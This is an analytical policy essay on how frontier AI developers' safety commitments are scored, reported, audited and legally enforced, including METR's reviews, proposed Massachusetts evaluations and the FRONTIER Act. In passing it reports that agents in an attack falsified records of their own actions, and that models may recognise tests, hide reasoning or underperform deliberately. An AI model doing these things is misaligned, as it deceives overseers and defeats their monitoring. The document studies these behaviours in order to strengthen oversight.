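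SaferAI discloses a possible conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24 percent. The study assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's score dates from before the company withdrew its promise to pause.

A high score does not show that a company keeps its promises. A developer could score well by defining a threshold that is far too high to be useful, while a careful developer that wrote little down would score badly. Scores can also miss conduct like xAI's in 2025. The company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them.

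### The AI Safety Index

The best-known ranking of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute also campaigns on AI safety, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It may therefore want to show that companies are doing badly, although a panel of AI experts assigns the grades. The summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using the American school scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3 points.

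The table compares its results with SaferAI's scores and with the results of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous summer.

| Company | SaferAI's framework score | Index, summer 2025 | Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 1.76 (C-) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 21% | 1.06 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
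| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | No framework found | 0.62 (F) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba | No framework found | Not graded | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 16% | 1.23 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | No framework found | 0.37 (F) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | No framework found | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

Both studies rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, which makes it less likely that the institute's views determined the order. Their rankings of other companies differ more. SaferAI placed Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes threat scenarios and monitoring more explicitly, while Google's uses more discretionary wording. The Index also covers matters outside the frameworks, on which Google scores well above Meta.

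The three leading companies got their best grades for sharing information, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B- each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their worst grades were for "existential safety", where none scored above a D+. Companies can be fairly open about their work and still lack a convincing plan for the most extreme risks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

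The 2026 reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that openly withdraws a promise has not broken it, but anyone who relied on the promise is no better off than if the company had broken it.

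### Promises made to governments

The older evidence concerns commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of them scored zero.

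A zero in that study meant that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. A high score also did not guarantee good security, because OpenAI, the top scorer, later had the serious security failures of July and September 2026.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check because signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. When Stelling and colleagues did their study, six signatories still had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some of the companies in the study had joined after the Seoul summit. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it must now send a framework to the AI Office, though the public may never see it.

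### Late, missing and thin reports

Model reports are a better test of developers' conduct than frameworks because each report has a natural deadline, the day the model is released. Several companies missed that deadline in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling the release experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 in July without a model card and published one about six weeks later.

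Google's and OpenAI's explanations show how a company can avoid a promise by choosing what to call a model. California's law now limits this by requiring a transparency report by the day of deployment for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer calls it. Grok 4 apparently exceeded that threshold. GPT-4.1 might not have, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train the model.

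Even a report published on time can explain too little. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He found that the companies often reported that a model did well on tests of biological or hacking ability, then concluded that it was not dangerous without explaining why the results supported that conclusion.

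In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from models automating its research was low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. According to the review, the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and much of the other evidence was not public. But Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and METR expected the company to revise the public report.

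Anthropic's work with METR provides better examples. For a 2025 pilot report on sabotage risks, Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted drafts so that METR could judge what the public would not see. METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. In September 2026, Anthropic included an outside evaluation by METR in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) reports that it was unpaid and that it approved the final text after Anthropic had a chance to edit it. It relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Because these terms were published, readers can see that the assessment was preliminary.

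Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, its second of the year, also disclosed that one of the company's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, had left a gap for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap was apparently open when the company published its February report, so that report had overestimated the safeguards. Anthropic raised its risk rating for two of the four dangers it assesses, though neither went above "low".

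In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz says he at first doubted that such reports would be useful but changed his mind after reading Anthropic's. He thought the company had revealed a good deal that it did not have to, but his favourable view assumes that it did not leave out the worst. The next outside review examined part of that assumption.

### What the August report left out

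In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Doubling the pace of progress was part of the company's threshold for automated research. METR also had access to the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

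METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 amounts to about 11 days of progress a year at the old rate, far less than the uncertainty in either number. METR concluded in November that the public report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

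Anthropic's statement was true, as was Larkspur's one-line claim that its model had scored below the threshold, but both companies reported only which side of a line their best estimate fell on and left out how close it was. It would still be hard to show that Anthropic had broken SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

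On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Most of its team concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

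Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that evidence about unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold five days after METR published its findings.

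Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

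That reason is plausible. A company that explained exactly how AI had doubled its pace of research would be showing its rivals how to do the same, and faster progress everywhere could increase the danger. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was withheld for each reason. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, with a few marked exceptions, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The evidence about accelerating research matters more for Anthropic's threshold, and it is also the evidence the company has most reason to hide.

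### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Only weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made an allegation against OpenAI that could become the law's first test. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as its first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

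OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company had explained this reading in the system card published with the model. Its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

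The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already scored highest in the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had supported SB 53, did not find the documents ambiguous.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the outcome is unknown, and the public may not learn whether there was an inquiry at all.

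OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by amending its framework first, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point when he called a possible violation embarrassing because the law requires so little. The case shows that SB 53 now gives critics a legal argument as well as a moral one. It also shows how much a company gains from ambiguity in rules it wrote itself, especially if only the company can test the deciding fact.

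### Did reporting improve once it became compulsory?

SB 53 has clearly led developers to publish more documents, but it is less clear that the documents are better. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, weeks before the law took effect, and OpenAI published its own in May 2026. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary framework instead of its compliance framework because the voluntary one was more comprehensive.

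The Index shows no general improvement either. California's SB 53 took effect between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. Among the five American companies, Meta's overall grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same. These grades are a crude measure of the law's effect, because they also cover current harms and plans for controlling much more capable AI, both of which the law barely addresses.

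The average score of the seven companies in both the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions rose by 0.07 points, or by 0.18 if xAI is left out. With so few companies, a single one can substantially change the average. Neither increase is strong evidence of improvement, particularly since the institute also increased the number of indicators from about 30 to 37.

Researchers also lack a comparison group of similar companies that the laws don't cover. The EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and both apply to most of the leading developers. Over the same period, models became far more dangerous and the companies revised their frameworks. If reports improved in 2026, researchers could not tell whether the cause was the law, public criticism or the July attack on Hugging Face. Companies also send some of the new reports to the AI Office or the state of California in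 confidence, so the public cannot see them.

The most informative disclosures of 2026, Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them, were voluntary, though laws may have encouraged them indirectly, since a company that expects an audit has reason to practise. The clearest benefit of legal requirements so far, though a narrow one, is that a large developer now risks a fine if it releases a model above California's threshold without a report. xAI faced no such risk when it released a model without a report in July 2025.

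None of these scores measures safety directly. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in both studies, but their models caused several of the worst known incidents of 2026. The rankings may still be right, because a company with weaker monitoring could have had similar incidents without noticing them.

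## Who checks the assessments?

A developer with no reported incidents may be careful or may have just not noticed its failures, and someone has to look inside the company to find out which. This could be the developer's own staff, an auditor it pays, an independent evaluator that tests its models, or a government institute. They differ in what they can see and in what they risk by reporting bad news.

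### The possible checkers

The developer's staff can see almost everything. They can test a model at any stage of training, read its data and question the colleagues who built the monitoring. They also know the company's plans, so they will always write most of a pre-training assessment. But managers can overrule them, as OpenAI's executives did when two employees warned about security before the July 2026 incidents.

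An auditor needs unredacted reports, test logs, records of release decisions and interviews with staff more than it needs access to the model. Illinois will require audits like this from 2028. But an auditor that never tests the model has to trust the company's account of how dangerous the model is.

Independent evaluators test the model and form their own view of the danger, but they may not be free to share it. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should consider its early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to reveal what it found.

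A government institute doesn't need the developer's fees, and it can use secret information about weapons that private testers cannot see. But the institute needs the developer's permission if testing is voluntary, and a new government may change the institute's priorities.

### What each kind of access reveals

Suppose an evaluator wants to verify that Larkspur's model scored 12 out of 60 on the biology tasks. They could confirm the score by giving the model the same tasks, but that would not reveal that Larkspur had discarded an earlier run or that one of its graders thought the marking was too strict. The test logs would show the discarded run, and an interview might bring out the grader's opinion.

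| Access | What a checker can learn | What stays uncertain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public model | Whether it gives dangerous help when asked | Whether the company's published results are right |
| A version without safeguards | What an attacker could get by defeating them | Whether a low score means inability or refusal |
| The model's visible reasoning | Signs that it cheated, held back or recognised the test | How it reached its answers |
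| Training and testing records | Which tests the company ran, dropped or repeated | Whether it published only its best results |
| Staff | How people made decisions and who disagreed | Whether the company follows its written procedures |
| Live internal systems | Whether monitoring and containment work in practice | Whether the model is safe inside the company |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access that any user has. Its lead author, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an auditing body launched in January 2026 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). AVERI stands to benefit from more auditing, but its proposed scale of audits is useful because it shows what each kind would miss.

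| Level | Length | Rough cost | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any concealment |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Carelessness and selective reporting | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and any large hidden run | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
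| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the two highest levels infeasible in January 2026. The cost figures are rough estimates.

They also warn that an accurate audit of one model can still lead to wrong conclusions about the company. Developers have many models at once, including research versions with more permissions than the public product. A flawless audit of OpenAI's released models in June would have missed the unreleased model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

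### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 GovAI proposed closing that gap by having independent evaluators work in the developer's offices, with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The evaluators would use the live systems, question staff and read internal records, then compare what they learned from each. The developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request.

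METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents. The evaluator found several weaknesses unknown to the company. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote tester would therefore probably have missed it, as Anthropic's staff did even with that knowledge.

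In the second trial, in July and August, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the Hugging Face attack. They planned two days on site and needed six. They spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, but the models were often unreliable. They estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their own actions. An auditor who relied on such records alone could reach the wrong conclusion even if the company had been honest.

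The investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect data from OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI could redact nearly anything that was not already public. Charnock and colleagues want firmer terms, under which evaluators would stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. Later, the worst cases could go to a government.

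The US nuclear regulator already stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and bank examiners have a continuous presence at the largest American banks. Amodei has promised outside reviewers ongoing access at Anthropic, with desks and company laptops, and Altman has promised employee-like access at OpenAI, but both promises are voluntary.

The proposal focuses on AI used inside companies, but it would suit pre-training assessments well. An evaluator already on site to review the plans could later compare the checkpoint results with the forecast.

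### Testing by governments and METR

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) to test their models before release. Meta is not among the five. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were the last to join, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House in spring 2026. The agreements are meant to assess models' abilities and national security risks before public release, so they may not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use.

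Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown how much a government body can make public. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

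AISI also disclosed that the task was easier because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Readers can therefore see that the result does not prove the models would beat an alert security team. AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models. But the public read this at least two months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, too late to affect that release.

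METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had a wider scope and covered models that were still internal. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test the models, read their visible reasoning and see unpublished evidence about how the companies control their agents, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which of its unpublished evidence METR could make public. Charnock and colleagues note that METR did not need the companies' approval for the report itself. METR did remove some supporting details without marking each removal.

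### Massachusetts and Section 164

None of this testing is compulsory in the United States. Massachusetts could become the first state to require it. On 24 July 2026, its Senate passed an economic development bill that includes AI rules (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). Section 164 would require large frontier developers to hire outside evaluators to test their most capable models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days.

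The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment from the day before the vote, sets out how this would work. The developer would publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering its released models and any internal ones that are materially more capable. The evaluators would get unredacted documents, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. They would independently assess each catastrophic risk and the models' ability to automate AI research. They would also review the developer's report, stating whether its redactions were appropriate and whether they disagreed with any of its claims. METR did much the same for Anthropic's August report, but with Anthropic's permission.

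The evaluators would publish their findings within 30 days of giving them to the developer. A separate annual audit would check compliance, much as in Illinois. Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state could not use the findings to halt development.

The 120-day rule schedules evaluations by date, and no clause in the amendment requires one before training, internal use or release. Larkspur's entire 104-day training run could fit between two evaluations. This weakens OpenAI's main objection, that the evaluations would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. They would take up staff time, but a company could release a model without waiting for one. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart. OpenAI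 wants other states to copy Illinois, while Anthropic supports the Massachusetts rules.

Google's objection is harder to answer. The company argues that no testing standards exist yet, so neither results nor compliance would be certain (report in The Information, summarised in Drecksler, 2026, *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*). Under the amendment, the duty to evaluate begins on 1 January 2027 for established developers, but the attorney general has a year from the act's effective date to develop a plan that includes standards for evaluators. Several rounds of evaluation could take place before anyone defines who is qualified to carry them out.

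The House passed its version of the bill by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, without any rules on frontier AI. Six legislators, including Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules, have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. New rules let legislators hold formal sessions on such bills after July (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). The talks were still stuck on 3 December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The bill dies unless both chambers pass a common text by 5 January 2027, when the session ends. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her own proposal, would also have to agree.

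### Can outside checkers be trusted?

An auditor that relies on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it. The Massachusetts amendment would forbid payments that depend on the result. Evaluators would also have to tell the attorney general who funds them and what other work they do for the company, and the state could arrange public or pooled funding instead. Brundage and colleagues would go further at their third level, requiring someone other than the audited company to pay. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States.

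Rules about payment do not make evaluators fully independent, because evaluators also rely on developers for access to models. METR took no payment for its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, but it needs Anthropic's goodwill to see the next model. A legal right of access would help more than a ban on fees, because the company could no longer punish a critical evaluator by shutting it out. The company also should not be able to replace that evaluator with a milder one, so someone else may have to choose or approve the evaluator.

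Organisations that can do this work are also scarce. If Section 164 covered five companies, it would require about 15 evaluations and five audits a year. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December, and the federal FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed verification bodies. Evaluators who spend months inside one developer have less time for others. Strict independence rules shrink the pool further, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that builds them. Charnock and colleagues therefore favour disclosing and managing such ties over excluding everyone who has them.

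The supply of auditors should grow if the law guarantees demand, though probably not by January. The Massachusetts amendment would let a developer divide an evaluation among specialists and would have the attorney general support new organisations. New York is setting up a state-backed centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems and train researchers, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). Expanding quickly is risky because inexperienced auditors may simply tick boxes.

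Time is often short as well. METR had ten business days for its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and an evaluator who finds something odd on the ninth day has little time to investigate it. Allowing more time for testing before release would delay the product, but evaluators can instead start during training and test checkpoints while the run continues. If Larkspur admitted an evaluator at its first checkpoint, on day 12, the evaluator would have 92 days before training ended. A company nervous about such early access could begin by running the evaluator's tests itself.

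Developers worry most about security, since an outside evaluator might leak trade secrets, take them to a rival or lose a password to a hacker. Working on site reduces some of these risks because the evaluator uses the company's computers and does not need to reach the model over the internet. Companies can also vet evaluators and bar them from joining a competitor for a time. Both Illinois and the Massachusetts amendment would let a developer restrict note-taking and copying, but this weakens the check because an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes.

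### How much weight can a result bear?

Even a well-run evaluation can miss dangerous behaviour, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test and are becoming harder to monitor. A worrying result is therefore stronger evidence than a reassuring one. A model that breaks into AISI's network has shown it can do so under those conditions, but if it fails, the evaluator knows only that these testers did not see it succeed.

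Better access reduces doubt about the test results. A model's visible reasoning may show that it suspected a test, though models can learn to hide such thoughts. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tendency to deceive can appear partway through training and then disappear from view, so tests of earlier checkpoints may catch what tests of the finished model would miss. Records of the model's ordinary work inside the company let evaluators compare its behavior in tests with its behavior outside them.

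A developer can reasonably use a reassuring result to support a release, provided its other safeguards would still hold if the result were wrong, but should not use it to justify removing those safeguards. Larkspur's confidence interval, for example, does not account for the possibility that the model could have solved more of the tasks but did not try.

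## Should a poor assessment stop training or release?

An evaluator can find a serious danger and still have no power to stop a model's training or release. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic, and from 2028 an auditor in Illinois can report that a company broke its own framework, but neither can order the company to do anything. Duties like these only provide information, which reduces the danger if a board, a customer or a legislature acts on it.

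A law can give a bad result more force by requiring developers to get a regulator's approval before they proceed, or by letting them proceed unless the government finds a reason to order them to stop. The choice matters most when evidence is scarce, because the side that has to prove its case will usually lose. Before training, a strict approval requirement would probably hold back many safe models, while a government that could only issue stop orders would probably miss some dangerous ones.

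The United States has no statute of either kind written for AI, but the government still halted a model in 2026. On 12 June it used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its model Fable 5. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, as Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, explains in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He leaves open whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials improvised it under powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

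### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act would replace that kind of improvisation with a procedure. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Its five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill drew on a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which the two had published in June (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte.

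The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers into three tiers. Each tier has the duties of the tier above it in the table, plus its own. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or begun to | Transparency report by deployment; incident reports within 72 hours |
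| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework; annual compliance audit; summaries of internal risks every three months; disclosure statement |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

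The bill's revenue floor of $50 million over three years would bring in some companies that California's framework duty does not cover, because California's threshold is $500 million in a single year. A company below the bill's floor would avoid the framework requirement however much it spent on AI. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models would probably stay outside the bill.

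The transparency report resembles California's and is also due by the day of deployment. If a developer redacted it, the government would still get the full text, which California does not require. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Bullock thought a similar power was one of the best features of the June draft, because xAI can comply with California's law using a framework that describes its safeguards in little detail.

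Under the bill, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and would face a penalty of $10,000 for each day without one. The statement, like those in New York and Illinois, covers only the company's identity, owners and contacts. The company renews it once a year, not for each model, and the bill does not let officials refuse it on the grounds that a planned training run is dangerous. Larkspur could file its statement in January and start a training run in June without telling the government anything about the model.

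### What would happen after a bad report?

The annual audit would check only whether a large developer had followed its own framework. For the very largest developers, a verification organisation would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The Commerce Department would license these organisations and could revoke a licence if, for example, models the organisation had verified proved too risky. The developer would choose which licensed organisation to hire.

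The organisation would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a sensible question, but there is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass deaths, so two competent organisations could disagree about the same evidence. The bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be the main thing keeping them honest.

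They would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. If a report recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the organisation would then have seven days to say whether it was adequate. The developer would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The bill does not directly require the developer to make the recommended changes, although the Commerce Department could write rules on when corrections are mandatory. Bullock found the same weakness in the June draft, under which a company could hire an auditor, open its records and then ignore the advice. A poor assessment would therefore embarrass a company and alert the government, but it would not necessarily stop training or release.

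### How the government could stop a model

Section 8 of the July bill adds a stop order, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk on the scale the bill uses to define catastrophic risk. A verification organisation that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to act.

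The process starts with a provisional order, which would lapse after 45 days at most. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step in an emergency. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The government would have to show adequate evidence, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose would judge the case.

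To continue the restriction, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, with new findings each time. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is hard to prove. No court could review a provisional order before a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer could be stopped for up to 45 days without ordinary judicial review.

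Suppose that on day 69 of Larkspur's run, outside testers discover that the model can escape its containment, and the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 72. The order could last until day 117, although Larkspur had planned to finish on day 104. At $2 an hour for each of its 100,000 chips, 45 idle days would cost $216 million, unless the company used the chips for other work. If Larkspur defied the order, it could face a penalty of $10 million a day, about twice the daily cost of the chips, and anyone who wilfully defied it could face up to ten years in prison. Unlike California's maximum fine, this penalty would make obeying the order cheaper than defying it.

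The order could let Larkspur continue training on the condition that the model had no access to tools, either for the whole run or until the new containment passed a test. Such conditions would deal with many of the dangers that appeared in 2026 and cost much less than a complete halt.

It is less clear whether the Secretary could stop a run before it began. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, Larkspur's model would not qualify until about day 12. Officials could argue that "development" must include a planned run, but a court might not agree. An existing order could cover a later model trained largely on the outputs or weights of a restricted one, so the government would have clearer power to block a dangerous model's successors than the original.

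The standard for an order is also high. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a reportable loss of control under this bill, because the bill does not require anyone to be hurt. But an official would have struggled to show that the model was about to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Section 8 would also limit the government, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the one against Fable 5 would be unenforceable if the government based it substantially on such a risk and did not follow the section's procedure. A president could give a different reason, such as ordinary trade policy, and the courts would have to decide whether it was the real reason.

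### Who would lose the power to regulate?

Federal preemption means a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Supporters want one national standard in place of many state ones, and Obernolte had long argued for it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model. Some Republicans also opposed it. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

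Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but concluded that its preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good. The draft defined development broadly enough to include choosing training goals, adjusting a model and deciding whether it was safe to release. Courts also tend to judge a law by its practical effect rather than its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively told slaughterhouses how to operate, which federal law did not let states do. By the same reasoning, a state law about the use of chatbots might be invalid if companies could comply only by training their models differently.

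Bullock argued that the draft would almost certainly have displaced parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps many state laws on chatbots and children. He worried more about future laws. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress, so Congress might have frozen the rules of 2026 until 2029 while the models kept improving. Bullock would have accepted a narrower deal in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents replaced state rules on the same subjects.

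The FRONTIER Act came close to that bargain. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. The preemption would be narrower than the draft's, but it would be permanent because the July bill dropped the three-year limit.

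The new wording would still displace most of what California, New York and Illinois require, along with the outside evaluations proposed in Massachusetts. It also refers to any requirement that a developer get approval before training or release, so states probably could not have required such approval for catastrophic risk, even though the bill itself did not require it.

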